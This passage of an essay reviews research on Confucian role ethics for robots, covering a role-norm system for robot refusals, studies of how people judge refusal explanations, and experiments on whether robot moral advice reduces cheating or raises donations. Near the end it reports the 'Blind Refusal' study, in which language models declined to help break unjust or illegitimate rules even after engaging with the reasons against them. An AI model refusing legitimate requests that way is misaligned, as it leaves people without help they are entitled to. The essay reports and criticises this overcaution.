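The survey has limits as a source of moral training data. The respondents were volunteers, and Liu asked readers of the blog to pass the survey on to students, friends and family, so the answers cannot be taken to represent the general public. According to the consent form, no answer was "right", but training a robot on the answers would mean treating some of them as right. If most respondents approved of a robot lying to a patient, that would show what they wanted from a robot, which may differ from what a virtuous person would do. This difference matters a good deal because Liu hopes to build robots without "our human foibles and moral failings".

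## Robots that refuse a request by citing their role

Liu ranks the duty to help people become morally better last. Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen, who worked together at the Colorado School of Mines, give it a much larger role. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues argued that roboticists should compare social robots by their effect on people's moral development as well as by the tasks they can complete. On this view, when someone asks a robot for help with something wrong, the robot owes that person an objection. Wen and Williams later helped build a program that produces such objections from a description of each party's role in relation to the others.

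### Why a robot would owe anyone a rebuke

The case for such refusals begins with an experiment in which participants read about or watched a person ordering a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room that contained two. After the robot asked which one the person meant, participants were more inclined to believe that the robot thought the act permissible, and they also found it more permissible themselves. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) call this evidence preliminary in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, but it suggests that a robot may accidentally weaken a moral norm if it clarifies an ambiguous request before checking whether the request is acceptable.

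This gives robots a reason to object, but for a reason to blame, Zhu and colleagues turn to Confucian friendship. Friends in the *Analects* are demanding, and a friend who only pleases you wastes a chance to help you develop *ren*. Zhu and colleagues think friendship is a useful model for robots that spend a long time with someone, such as those that care for children or the elderly. In the 2019 paper, they also cite *Analects* 1.8, where Confucius advises against accepting a friend who is not one's equal, and ask whether people should likewise look for robots that can make them better.

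According to Zhu and colleagues, a robot's rebuke may teach *shu* by reminding someone who has asked it to humiliate a colleague that nobody wants such treatment. It may also stir what Mengzi called the heart of shame, an inborn tendency that can grow into righteousness. The researchers expect a person who repeatedly feels this shame and reflects on it to start blaming themselves without the robot's help.

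The appeal to *shu* is awkward. The argument assumes that people don't want others to humiliate them, but few people want a rebuke that shames them either, so the negative golden rule, taken literally, counts against such a rebuke. A Confucian could answer that decent people do want their friends to correct them, and Sung's reading of *zhong* as sincere and sometimes unwelcome advice would support this answer. But then the test is what people would want on reflection, and somebody has to judge that on their behalf.

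Zhu and colleagues take two conditions on the duty to blame from Wang Fuzhi, a seventeenth-century Confucian. Blame should be timely, because a selfish desire recedes most easily when it has just appeared. It should also be given only when it is likely to make the person reflect. A robot should therefore speak up when it hears the request rather than after the deed. Timeliness is fairly easy to program, but predicting whether blame will make someone reflect requires a model of that person's mind and something like empathy. Zhu and colleagues can only point to ongoing research on both.

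They also concede that a polite hint may work better on a reflective person, and that a son's rebuke may not work on his father because of the difference in power. They add that robots seldom act as sons. That is true, but most robots are somebody's subordinate or property, so the problem is wider than they suggest.

### Five relationships for robots

Classical Confucianism has five main relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) thought only friendship clearly applied to robots. They proposed a new set of five, which designers can extend for a particular job.

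| Relationship | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and "ownee" | Ownership, unequal | An elderly person and a personal service robot |
| Supervisor and subordinate | Rank in an organization, unequal | An employee who gives a robot a cleaning task |
| Adept and novice | Skill or knowledge, unequal | A robot tutor and a child |
| Teammate and teammate | Work in an organization, equal | A robot and an astronaut doing maintenance |
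| Friend and friend | Social, equal | A robot companion and a child in hospital |

Most of these relationships are loose analogies to the Confucian ones. A supervisor is something like a ruler, and an adept something like an older brother. Ownership has no real counterpart and fits badly with the rest, because a Confucian ruler has duties to a minister, while an owner doesn't normally have duties to a possession. A robot can also only be the possession in that relationship, but it can be either the adept or the novice, and the adept-novice relationship may change as one party learns.

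The relationships a designer assigns to a robot affect what it does. If the designer lists the user as the robot's friend, the robot acquires a friend's duty to remonstrate, so it will object more often and perhaps more sharply. In their 2019 paper, Zhu and colleagues contrast the question "Would you be a good friend if you did that?" with the accusation "You are a bad friend for asking me to do that!" They suggest that the question encourages more self-reflection, while the accusation shows stronger commitment to the role and provokes more emotion. Self-reflection and commitment to one's role are both Confucian aims, and a designer may have to choose between them. This weakens the case for rebukes, because a question may be better at getting people to examine themselves.

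### How the role-norm system works

Robots that consider their role before obeying predate this project. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had already proposed five tests for a command, which *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) lists in order. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the act, is physically able to do it, can do it right now, and is obliged to do it by its social role, and whether the act would violate any norm. The fourth test, on social role, has no Confucian background and concerns whether the robot has to obey the person giving the command. The norms in the fifth test need not involve roles.

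In 2022 Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, put roles inside the norms themselves. Their system has three stores of information. One is a graph of relationships, in which each point is a person or robot, and each line between two points carries the pair of roles they hold toward each other. If a small humanoid robot called Nao teaches a student called Jesse, the line between them carries this label:

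*Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student)*

The second store is a knowledge base of facts about the present situation, such as *TakingExam(Jesse)*. It also holds the relationships from the graph. The third is a norm base, in which every norm has the same form:

*C ∧ Rel(aᵢ, aⱼ, Roleᵢ, Roleⱼ) ⇒ D Act(a, γ)*

*C* stands for the conditions under which the norm applies, and *Rel* for the relationship between the two parties. *Act* is a course of action γ by one of them, *a*. *D* is one of three operators: O for obligatory, P for permissible and F for forbidden. In words, when the context and the relationship both hold, the act has the stated moral status. The norm against giving answers in an exam becomes:

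*TakingExam(Jesse) ∧ Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F GiveAnswer(Nao, Jesse)*

Suppose Jesse asks Nao for the answer to question 7. The program takes the proposed act, *GiveAnswer(Nao, Jesse)*, and searches the norm base for norms that pass four tests. The norm's operator must be F, its act must match the proposed one, and its context and relationship must both be true according to the knowledge base. The norm above passes all four, so the program returns it and Nao refuses. If no norm passes, the program returns an empty set, and the act is not forbidden.

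The check is easy to follow and audit, which is an advantage over a system that learns good behaviour from examples and can't show its reasons. But it fails predictably when a relevant fact is missing. If nobody has told Nao that Jesse is taking an exam, the context test fails and the program allows Nao to hand over the answer. The 2022 check treats a fact as either present or absent, whereas an earlier format sketched by Williams and colleagues gave each fact upper and lower bounds on its probability, so that a robot could reason about uncertain facts.

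The algorithm also checks only for prohibitions, although the format can express obligations. It can therefore lead a robot to refuse when somebody asks it to do something wrong, but not to speak up about cheating it has merely noticed. Remonstrance in the full Confucian sense is an obligation of this kind.

### Four ways of saying no

Each norm that the check returns contains the information needed for an explanation. The program inserts some or all of it into sentence templates, and Wen and colleagues compared four versions.

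- The action explanation gives no reason. Nao tells Jesse that it cannot give the answer.
- The contextual explanation adds that Jesse is taking an exam, and that Nao should not give answers during one.
- The role explanation adds that Jesse is Nao's student, and that "a good teacher should not give their student answers".
- The contextual role explanation adds both the exam and the relationship.

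Only the last of these explanations includes the whole norm. The contextual explanation leaves out the relationship, and the role explanation leaves out the exam. If the robot doesn't mention the exam, its claim about teachers is false, because good teachers routinely give students answers once the exam is over.

All four refusals begin with what the robot cannot do. The robot never rebukes Jesse for asking or says what sort of student would ask. The study therefore tests role-based refusal, which is only part of what Zhu and colleagues argued for in 2020.

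### The online study

Wen and colleagues filmed the four explanations in four settings, making sixteen videos. They recruited 121 people online and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 120 watched four videos, with a different setting and explanation each time. Nearly all had little or no experience with robots.

After each video, participants rated the robot on a sixteen-item trust questionnaire with separate scales for reliability, capability, ethicality and sincerity. They also rated how well they understood the robot's decision-making and how intelligent it seemed. Wen and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayesian statistics. A Bayes factor of 10 for an effect means the data are ten times as likely under models that include the effect as under models that omit it.

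The clearest result is that refusals without a reason scored worse than refusals with any of the three kinds of explanation on reliability, capability, ethicality, understanding and intelligence, often with Bayes factors in the thousands or more. The evidence was much weaker for sincerity. The kind of explanation that worked best depended on the setting.

| Robot's role | Request it refused | Context it could cite | Relationship it could cite | What helped |
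|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley to take out the trash | The robot is in the workplace | Riley is its supervisor | Mainly the role |
| Teacher | Give the answer to question 7 | The student is taking an exam | The person asking is its student | Mainly the context |
| Teammate | Fetch Sam's toolbox | Sam is using it | Sam is its teammate | Either, about equally |
| Friend | Keep a meeting secret from Alex | The information is important to Alex | Alex is its friend | Neither, except for understanding |

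The differences for the subordinate and the teacher were substantial on some measures. On reliability, the Bayes factor favored the role explanation over the contextual one by about 206 when the robot was a subordinate, but favored the contextual explanation by about 33 when it was a teacher. Each participant saw only one explanation per setting, so these comparisons rest on fewer people than the full sample, about 30 per video if participants were evenly spread.

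Wen and colleagues rejected hierarchy as an explanation for the pattern. On that explanation, people would like a robot that defers to its supervisor and dislike one that uses its authority as a teacher to refuse a person. But participants were quite happy with the teacher robot when it cited its role and the exam together, even though it was using just as much authority in that version.

Their alternative, that people rewarded whichever fact they were missing, is more convincing. Viewers knew nothing about the relationships before each video began. Being in a workplace is no reason not to pass on a message about the trash, so the subordinate's refusal made sense only once viewers learned that Riley was the boss. In the exam room, the exam explained the refusal. Hiding important information from someone looks bad whether or not they are a friend, which may be why explanations added so little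 in the last setting. If so, roles matter to the listener as information, much as they do for a careful user of the golden rule, and the results don't show that people think in terms of role ethics. On the ethicality scale, the one closest to morality, Wen and colleagues found no evidence that the best explanation varied with the robot's role, which also counts against a deeper reading.

The office scene is also an odd test of a subordinate's duties. The robot declines to give its supervisor an order, which is closer to deference than to remonstrance, since it does not object to anything the supervisor has done. A Confucian minister earns his reputation by telling the ruler unwelcome things, and the study does not show how people would react to a robot that did so.

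### "Because I am your teacher"

Wen and colleagues noticed a further problem with the teacher's role explanation. If Nao refuses because Jesse is its student, a listener may infer that it would have agreed if Jesse were not, even though it would be wrong for almost anyone to help. They draw on the philosopher David Danks's view that trust involves beliefs about how someone would act in other circumstances. A robot that gives the wrong impression of how it would act in those circumstances invites misplaced trust, and it may seem to condone cheating by people in other roles. Wen and colleagues give the similar case of a robot that refuses to steal something because the trip would be noisy during quiet hours, without objecting to the theft itself.

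They conclude that robots should reason about such counterfactuals before they explain themselves. This would help, but the rule itself is too narrow. Suppose a cleaning robot with the same norm base is in the exam room, and Jesse asks it for the answer. The graph doesn't list the robot as Jesse's teacher, so the relationship test fails, the check returns an empty set, and the program allows the robot to help. "Because you are my student" was therefore an accurate report of the rule, but a robot that reasoned about counterfactuals with that rule would reach the wrong conclusion.

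The fix is to add a norm that forbids anyone from giving answers to a person taking an exam. The norm about teachers then becomes redundant for this request, although the role still matters elsewhere. For example, a teacher, unlike a cleaner, may owe Jesse an explanation of the question next week. The fix is clumsy because the format requires every norm to name a pair of roles, so a designer would need either a separate norm for each pair or an all-purpose role such as "person".

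In a related 2025 study, *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues looked at refusals that could cite a moral reason, a practical one, or both. They showed 97 people videos in which someone asks a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The contents determine how wrong the act is, and the movement determines how hard it is for the robot. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations and chose one of four refusals after each, for 291 choices in all.

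| Preferred refusal | Choices |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral reason and the robot's inability | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| The robot's inability only | 13 |

Almost nine in ten choices included the moral reason. Participants were split over whether the robot should mention its inability, and that split hardly changed with the coffee or the throwing. Some thought the robot's throwing ability was irrelevant when someone wanted to scald a sleeping woman. Others wanted a complete explanation, or hoped the person would stop asking after learning that the robot couldn't do it.

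A refusal that cites only inability has the same fault as "because you are my student", since it suggests that a stronger robot would have thrown the coffee. The preference for moral reasons is about as clear as such studies get, but participants thought even the mildest request was wrong, so the result may not carry over to requests that people disagree about. Hanson and colleagues had also told participants beforehand what the robot could do, which made inability a less useful reason for participants to hear. The moral reasons concerned rudeness, distress and harm to Gabbie, and none mentioned a role.

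### Whether a rule with a role in it is role ethics

Wen and colleagues describe their approach as pluralist, combining Confucian roles with the norms of deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by whether they follow moral rules. Williams and colleagues had earlier made the stronger claim that using relational roles as the "bedrock representation" helps keep the robot's decisions Confucian even if designers borrow norms from another theory.

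The formalism gives this claim little support. In the norm about the exam, the context and the relationship are both conditions joined by "and", and the program treats them the same way. Moving the relationship into the context would produce exactly the same verdicts. A Kantian can accept rules that mention roles, and professional codes contain many of them. For instance, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States requires engineers to put public safety first, which can be justified without appealing to Confucius.

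Some defenders of role ethics would object to the norm base itself. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021), in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, discuss the philosopher Peimin Ni's defence of Rosemont and Ames. According to Ni, a teacher's obligations in their theory, for example, emerge from how a particular teacher and student deal with each other, not from preset standards for the abstract role. A fixed list of norms is more rigid than this, even if each role has its own list.

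Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise. A woman called Tina buys a companion robot that comes with some general obligations of companionship. As it learns her habits and goals, it refines those obligations and perhaps drops a few. This approach is closer to the Confucian picture, and Wen's (2023) doctoral dissertation took a step toward it by showing how a robot can learn norms and choose how specific to make them based on the strength of the evidence. The approach is also riskier, because if Tina often asks for help with small deceptions, the robot could come to regard helping her as part of being a good companion. Somebody has to decide which obligations the robot may never unlearn, and those obligations will be much like ordinary rules.

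The Confucian contribution is therefore easier to see in the questions a designer asks than in the logic. A designer using this format has to state how the parties are related before writing any norm, and has to consider how the robot's reply will affect the person who hears it. These habits are useful, but they don't give the robot a different kind of moral reasoning.

### Who writes the norms

Wen and colleagues chose the norms in their study as representative examples, and they acknowledge that it is hard to decide where norms should come from. They worry most that a norm base may end up holding only the values of people in power. They want future researchers to find out which roles and norms matter to marginalized groups, and to build those in.

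The 2021 paper shows why the question of whether a role is good can't be left for later. Christine Swanton, a philosopher it discusses, shares the worry about simple role ethics because a community may approve of a role that isn't good. Kathleen Higgins, another philosopher it discusses, fears that strong demands to conform will hurt people who play their roles in unusual ways. Zhu and colleagues accept that designers need standards from outside the roles, but they expect judgments of what is benevolent in a given role to rest on norms that encode a community's consensus. If the problem lies in that consensus, relying on those norms won't solve it.

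Even a fair consensus may leave conflicts within a role. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take medication. The role includes both improving the patient's health and respecting the patient's choices, and reflecting on what a caregiver is doesn't settle which comes first. In the 2022 format, a designer could write one norm that obliges the robot to give the medicine and another that forbids it to press an unwilling patient. The check would find the prohibition without examining the obligation, so the robot would respect the refusal. That may well be the right result, but it would follow from how the search works, without anyone having weighed the two duties.

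The check also doesn't test whether a norm deserves obedience. Language models can show a similar fault without an explicit norm base. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help breaking rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. The models engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases but declined to help regardless. A robot that refuses by citing its role could easily have the same fault. The norm "A good subordinate should not give commands to their supervisor" is reasonable when the command concerns the trash, but much less so when Riley is about to step in front of a forklift.

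### Whether a robot may blame anyone

Refusing a request and trying to improve the person who made it need different justifications. Nao limits only its own conduct when it withholds the answer, but when it scolds Jesse for the sake of Jesse's character, it takes on a role that Jesse may never have given it. Zhu and colleagues cite Liu's rule about moral improvement in support, but that rule requires only a refusal when a student is just trying to get answers.

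The charge of paternalism is strongest against rebukes that aim to shame. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) uses politeness theory to explain the social harm of rebukes. Calling out a violation makes the violator look bad in front of others and seems like an attempt to control them. People think less of robots whose harshness doesn't match the seriousness of the offence. A robot could scale its tone to the offence, but this only makes the paternalism more tactful. Wang Fuzhi's condition of expected usefulness is a better safeguard because a robot following it would keep quiet when blame won't help. So is Confucius's advice to stop when a friend won't listen.

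Another question is whether the robot has the standing to blame anybody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the typical case of blame one person wrongs another, who responds with resentment and a rebuke. Nao has suffered no wrong and resents nothing. Miller (2025) argues in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* that existing robots cannot properly hold a role such as teacher, because such roles carry moral rights and duties that robots cannot recognize. A robot also cannot literally be a friend, since it doesn't care about anyone. If Miller is right, the role explanation rests on the false premise that Nao is Jesse's teacher, when it only performs some of a teacher's tasks.

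Blame is normally reciprocal, too. *Robots to Blame?* (2020) argues that blaming a robot is irrational and morally wrong in itself. If so, a robot could scold Jesse for cheating, but Jesse could not sensibly blame the robot for leaking the exam. The premise is open to dispute. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin challenges the near-consensus that robots cannot be responsible agents by looking at how people actually hold one another responsible.

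Zhu and colleagues answer the objection in their 2020 paper by saying that even if robots are merely technology, a Confucian can ask whether the technology helps people to reflect. On that view a robot needs no standing to rebuke someone, just as an alarm clock needs no authority over the sleeper. But the robot, unlike the alarm clock, presents itself as a disappointed friend, and shame works on Jesse only if Jesse takes it for an agent whose opinion counts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on people seeing robots as agents, and reply that people do. That is good evidence that the method could work, but it does little to show that the method is honest. Williams and colleagues add that people may hear the correction as coming from the robot's designer or distributor, and resent it. Their resentment would be reasonable, since the designer chose the norm and the tone.

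A robot can avoid much of this by giving the moral reason without the reproach. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that disobey unsafe orders, includes a "constructive" refusal in which a robot declines to lift an overloaded crate and offers to fetch a dolly instead. In the exam room, Nao could say that giving answers during an exam would be unfair to the other students, and offer to go over question 7 afterwards. Nao would then make no claim about Jesse's character, and the reply would still be good if Nao turned out not to be a teacher.

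## Experiments on whether role-based moral advice from robots works

The study of refusals, with 120 viewers, measured what people think of a robot that cites its role. Zhu and colleagues' argument for remonstrance also depends on whether a robot's words change what people do, because otherwise the robot can't help them become better. From 2021 on, Boyoung Kim, Elizabeth Phillips and several of the researchers behind that argument tested this. They had robots give people short moral advice, some of it about roles, and then counted lies, donations or careless mistakes.

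These experiments measure persuasion. The robots followed a script and made no moral decisions, so the results don't show whether a robot that reasons from roles acts well. A robot might also use role-based appeals to defraud people, for example by saying "a good friend would lend me the money". But the Confucian case for rebukes includes the claim that people will respond to them, and the experiments are a reasonable test of that claim.

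### A die that only the player sees

Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small jobs for pay. Participants could roll a virtual die on a separate website as many times as they liked, but were asked to report the first number. The bonus rose in 20-cent steps from 10 cents for a one to 90 cents for a five, and a six paid nothing. A Nao robot, introduced as a research assistant, explained the game in video clips.

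The researchers could not see the rolls, so they could not catch any individual liar. They could still detect lying in a group, because about a sixth of the players should roll each number. Suppose that everyone who rolls a five reports it, and that a share *c* of the others falsely claim one. The share *f* of the group that claims a five is then:

*f = 1/6 + (5/6) × c*

If half of a group claims a five, *c* is 40%. The formula ignores smaller lies, such as reporting a two as a four.

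Before rolling, three of the four groups heard one sentence of advice from the robot. Kim and colleagues based the rule-based advice on deontology, the identity-based advice on virtue ethics and the role-based advice on Confucian role ethics.

| Advice | Wording | Claimed a five | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the instructions | 18 of 51 (35%) | 5 of 51 (10%) |
| Rule-based | "cheating to maximize your bonus is morally wrong behavior" | 20 of 53 (38%) | 3 of 53 (6%) |
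| Identity-based | "cheating to maximize your bonus will make you a cheater" | 23 of 48 (48%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
| Role-based | "a good MTurk community member would not cheat" at the expense of other workers | 20 of 47 (43%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |

These figures cover 199 of the 240 people who finished. The researchers dropped the rest because their sound or video failed a check, or because the bonus they claimed did not match the number they reported. Cheating was common in every group. About 33 of the 199 would be expected to roll a six by chance, but only 12 reported one. By the formula above, about 22% of those who could have falsely reported a five did so without advice, and about 31% after role-based advice.

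People given role-based advice appeared slightly less honest than people given none. But no group differed significantly from the group without advice, and groups of about 50 are too small for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of role-based advice on claims of a five runs from roughly 12 percentage points fewer to 27 more, so the advice could have made people a little more honest or considerably less honest.

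Kim and colleagues saw preliminary signs that rule-based advice worked better than identity-based or role-based advice. They compared each group's reported die rolls with what a fair die would produce, and found stronger evidence of a departure in the identity group (p = .02) and the role group (p = .06) than in the rule group (p = .11). This is a weak basis for ranking the messages, because one group can differ significantly from a fair die while another does not, even if the two groups don't differ significantly from each other. The rule group also claimed slightly more fives than the group that heard no advice.

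The comparison group also had a problem, because the "no advice" participants had already heard a moral reason not to cheat. The robot had told everybody that the next participant would share the same 90 cents, and that cheating would leave that person with less. The role-based advice mostly repeated this warning. The warning was also false, because the researchers paid the full 90 cents to everyone who claimed any bonus. Only the 12 people who admitted to a six received no bonus.

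### The same advice from a human being

This failure could mean that the advice was weak or that people don't take moral advice from robots. To find out which, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) ran a larger version of the experiment with 663 MTurk participants and presented it at a workshop later that year. Some participants watched the Nao robot deliver the messages, and others watched a human research assistant deliver the same ones. This time the researchers recorded the real rolls as well as the reported ones, so they knew who had cheated.

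None of the robot's messages had a significant effect. When the human gave the one-sentence role-based advice, however, participants cheated less than those who heard no advice from the human, with an odds ratio of 0.38 (p = .0465). The odds of cheating are the number of people who cheated divided by the number who didn't. If 30 people in 100 cheated without advice, an odds ratio of 0.38 would mean that about 14 in 100 cheated with it.

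This is the best result for role-based advice in any of the cheating studies, but it is fragile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.95, so the true effect could be very small. The study tested three messages from two advisers, and even if no message worked, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one result this extreme among the six comparisons. Kim and colleagues also reported no direct test of whether the human's role-based advice worked better than the robot's.

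If the difference is real, it counts against using role ethics in robots, because the message worked when a human delivered it but not when a robot did. A Confucian might not be surprised, since the right to correct somebody depends on how the two people are related. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021) similarly notes that the norms of moral advice may change with the roles of the adviser and the listener, and may differ for humans and robots. But neither the human research assistant nor the robot was a fellow MTurk worker, so a shared role can't explain why people listened to the human and not the robot.

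Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) then reported three studies in which robot advice did not reduce cheating, whether the robot appealed to rules, identity or roles. Introducing the robot as a machine with moral capacities made no difference. Small effects are hard to exclude, but three studies without an effect are less likely than one to be due to chance.

The 2024 studies also found, unexpectedly, that participants who credited the robot with more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues explain this by psychological reactance, people's tendency to push back when they feel their freedom is being restricted. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that making a robot seem more moral makes people less honest. It still complicates Zhu and colleagues' case for rebukes, which relies on people seeing robots as moral agents. If Kim and colleagues are right, seeing a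 robot as a moral agent, which is supposed to make its rebukes effective, also makes people resist them.

### Lottery tickets and a robot in the room

Role-based advice did better when the researchers changed almost everything else about the experiment. For *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (2023), Kim, Wen and colleagues brought students at George Mason University into a laboratory. Each student spent 15 minutes copying invoices into an online form and received nine tickets for a draw for $50 gift cards. Pepper, a humanoid robot larger than the Nao, then described a real fundraiser for students in difficulty at the university and encouraged the participant to give some tickets away. The robot shut down before the participant decided, so that the choice was private.

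Both versions of the advice first told participants that the decision was entirely up to them. The rule-based version then said that "every human" has an obligation to follow moral principles, including helping people in need. The role-based version reminded participants that they belonged to the university's student community and had responsibilities to its other members. It added that one of their friends, or a friend of a friend, might need help, and that a morally responsible friend would donate.

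Among the 61 students in the analysis, the median donation was seven tickets after role-based advice and four after rule-based advice. The groups overlapped a good deal. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who heard role-based advice would have given more about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. Kim and colleagues reported a p-value of .048 from a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. The test is defensible because they had predicted that direction, but a two-tailed test would have given about .10.

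The experiment had no group without advice, so the role-based advice may have raised donations or the rule-based advice may have lowered them. Kim and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because, oddly, students in the rule-based group who said they felt closer to other students had given less (r = −0.61). There was no such relationship in the role-based group. The students rated their closeness after donating, and Kim and colleagues speculate that those who had given little were trying to repair their self-image.

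It is also unclear why role-based advice did better here than in the die-rolling studies, because the experiment's design cannot separate the several differences between them. The robot was physically present, spoke for a paragraph instead of a sentence, and asked for generosity, whereas the earlier robots had warned against cheating. It also told people they were free to refuse, which may have reduced reactance.

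The role-based message also had the advantage that the money was for people like the listener. Kim and colleagues warn that the same appeal could encourage favouritism if students had to divide tickets between their own group and outsiders. The Confucian tradition tolerates some partiality, as the story of the stolen sheep suggests. A charity that raises money for strangers abroad would probably want its robot to make a different appeal.

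### Reflection and practice

Confucians expect people to improve through long reflection and practice, so a single reminder is a poor test of their view. Wen, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, came upon some evidence about reflection more or less by accident. In four online experiments, 316 participants counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades, one on hatters and the other on coopers. Between the passages, a Nao robot gave one of three messages:

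- The norm-based message told participants that they were obligated to provide good data if they accepted payment.
- The role-based message told them that "a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing high quality data".
- The control message only thanked them and asked them to continue.

Wen and colleagues expected the norm-based message to work best in such a short encounter. They wanted to measure attitudes with a 21-item questionnaire about doing paid work well, but worried that filling it in might change how carefully people worked, so they varied when participants filled it in. In the table, Bayes factors above 1 are evidence that the message affected counting errors, though Wen and colleagues treat values between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

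| Experiment | Participants | Order of events | Bayes factor for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Questionnaire, task, message, questionnaire, task | 0.49 |
| 2 | 48 | Questionnaire, task, message, task, questionnaire | 0.30 |
| 3 | 108 | Task, message, task, questionnaire | 0.11 |
| 4 | 105 | Task, message, questionnaire, task | 15.1 |

In Experiment 4, participants who heard the role-based message improved more than those who heard the control message (Bayes factor 17.6) or the norm-based message (7.8). Wen and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire let people reflect on their role before they returned to work. In Experiment 2, where people rated their attitudes after the second task, the role-based message improved attitudes toward careful work more than the norm-based message (Bayes factor 5.2) or the control message (4.2). Wen and colleagues think that putting the role into practice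 strengthened the norm.

Both explanations fit Confucian ideas about moral development very well, but they were proposed after the results were known. Experiment 1 also put a questionnaire between the message and the second task, and the role-based message did not help there. Wen and colleagues reply that those participants had already completed the questionnaire once before the first task, which left less room for improvement. That may be so, but the positive results could also be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge, because only two of the 16 analyses of errors, time and attitudes across the four experiments favoured an effect. The questionnaire also repeatedly mentioned a job that one is paid to do, which resembled the role-based message more closely than the norm-based one.

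Wen, Kim and colleagues then tested the idea deliberately in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They gave 119 people on the recruitment site Prolific the same counting task and either the norm-based or the role-based message. Half of the participants then wrote two answers about what the robot had said and how convincing it was. They had to spend at least three minutes and write at least 300 characters on each answer.

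The people who reflected made 3.6 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, while the others made 0.2 fewer. The difference is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the Bayes factor for an effect of reflection was 34.8. The type of message apparently made no difference (Bayes factor 0.193), and there was moderate evidence that the effect of reflection did not depend on the message (0.255).

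Wen and colleagues call this a successful conceptual replication. The result for reflection did replicate, but the special advantage of role-based language in Experiment 4, which was the part that favoured role ethics, did not reappear. People used more role-related words after the role-based message (about 2.1 on average) than after the norm-based message (0.6), but they did not seem to reflect more, and they wrote somewhat less.

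Even the benefit of reflection is hard to interpret, because everyone in the replication heard a moral message. No group spent six minutes writing about something else, or about the robot's instructions without any moral content. The writing exercise may have worked because people thought about their obligations, because they had a break from a tedious task, or because two compulsory essays on the importance of accuracy made it obvious what the researchers wanted.

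### Whether "a good MTurk community member" is a Confucian role

Kim and colleagues distinguish Confucian role ethics from other virtue ethics by its concern with specific people, such as one's parent, child, teacher or spouse. Their own role-based advice about cheating does not fit this description, because an MTurk worker doesn't know who the next participant will be and will never meet that person. The two share no history, and no ritual from which either could have learned what they owe the other. Wen and colleagues' format for role norms requires two parties with matching roles, and here the second party is whoever signs up next.

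The die-rolling game suits the ordinary golden rule almost perfectly, because the next participant will be in exactly the same position as the current one and the two can swap places without any adjustment for who they are. The part of the message about cheating "at the expense of other MTurkers" appeals to harm, which a utilitarian could also cite. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether Confucian advice prevents cheating, though they do show that a robot's sentence about communities did not reduce it.

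Online workers do have standards of their own, and Wen and colleagues report that many have told them they take the work seriously and want to contribute to science. Williams and colleagues had already added teammates to the classical relationships, so including a community of workers is not a large extension. The main problem is that the message names a community but no relationship within it.

The later experiments came closer to Confucian role relationships. A paid participant and a researcher have roles with duties to each other, although their relationship lasts only a few minutes and comes from a contract. The donation study appealed to friendship, a classical Confucian relationship, but extended it to students the listener might never have met.

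The counting studies also depart from Sung's reading of *zhong*, in which a person gives advice out of sincere concern for the listener's good. The robot's reminder to count carefully mainly served the researchers, who had written it. Wen and colleagues warn that companies could similarly use persuasive robots to push workers into overwork.

A better test would use a role that matters to the person. For example, a household robot that has been in a family's home for a year might remind a son that he promised to visit his father, and researchers could compare this with a reminder that people should keep their promises. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and it would raise its own ethical questions. But Confucius compared self-cultivation to building a mountain one basket of earth at a time (*Analects* 9.19), and a half-hour experiment can test only the beginning of that process.

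### Participants outside the United States

Most participants in these studies were American, and Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the donation experiment in East Asian countries with a long Confucian tradition. In the first die-rolling study, they had expected role-based advice to work better on Americans with collectivist attitudes. They found no significant relationship between collectivism and the bonus people claimed after role-based advice (r = .17, p = .26), but only 47 people heard that advice.

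*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, compared robot and human preachers at temples in Japan and Singapore. In Kyoto, the researchers surveyed 398 people leaving a Buddhist temple after a sermon by either a human priest or Mindar, a robot preacher. According to The Medical Republic's *Gimme that old time human-mediated religion*, 80% of those who heard the human donated, compared with 68% of those who heard the robot. The researchers did not randomly assign visitors to a preacher, so the two audiences may have differed from the start.

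In a Singapore experiment, Cosmos reports, either a human or a Pepper robot delivered the same sermon at a Taoist temple on randomly selected days, and the researchers gave 239 visitors five Singapore dollars each to keep or donate. Those who heard the robot donated less. *Robot Preachers Get Less Respect, Fewer Donations* reports that they were also less willing to pass on the message or hand out flyers, although they rated the robot as only slightly less credible.

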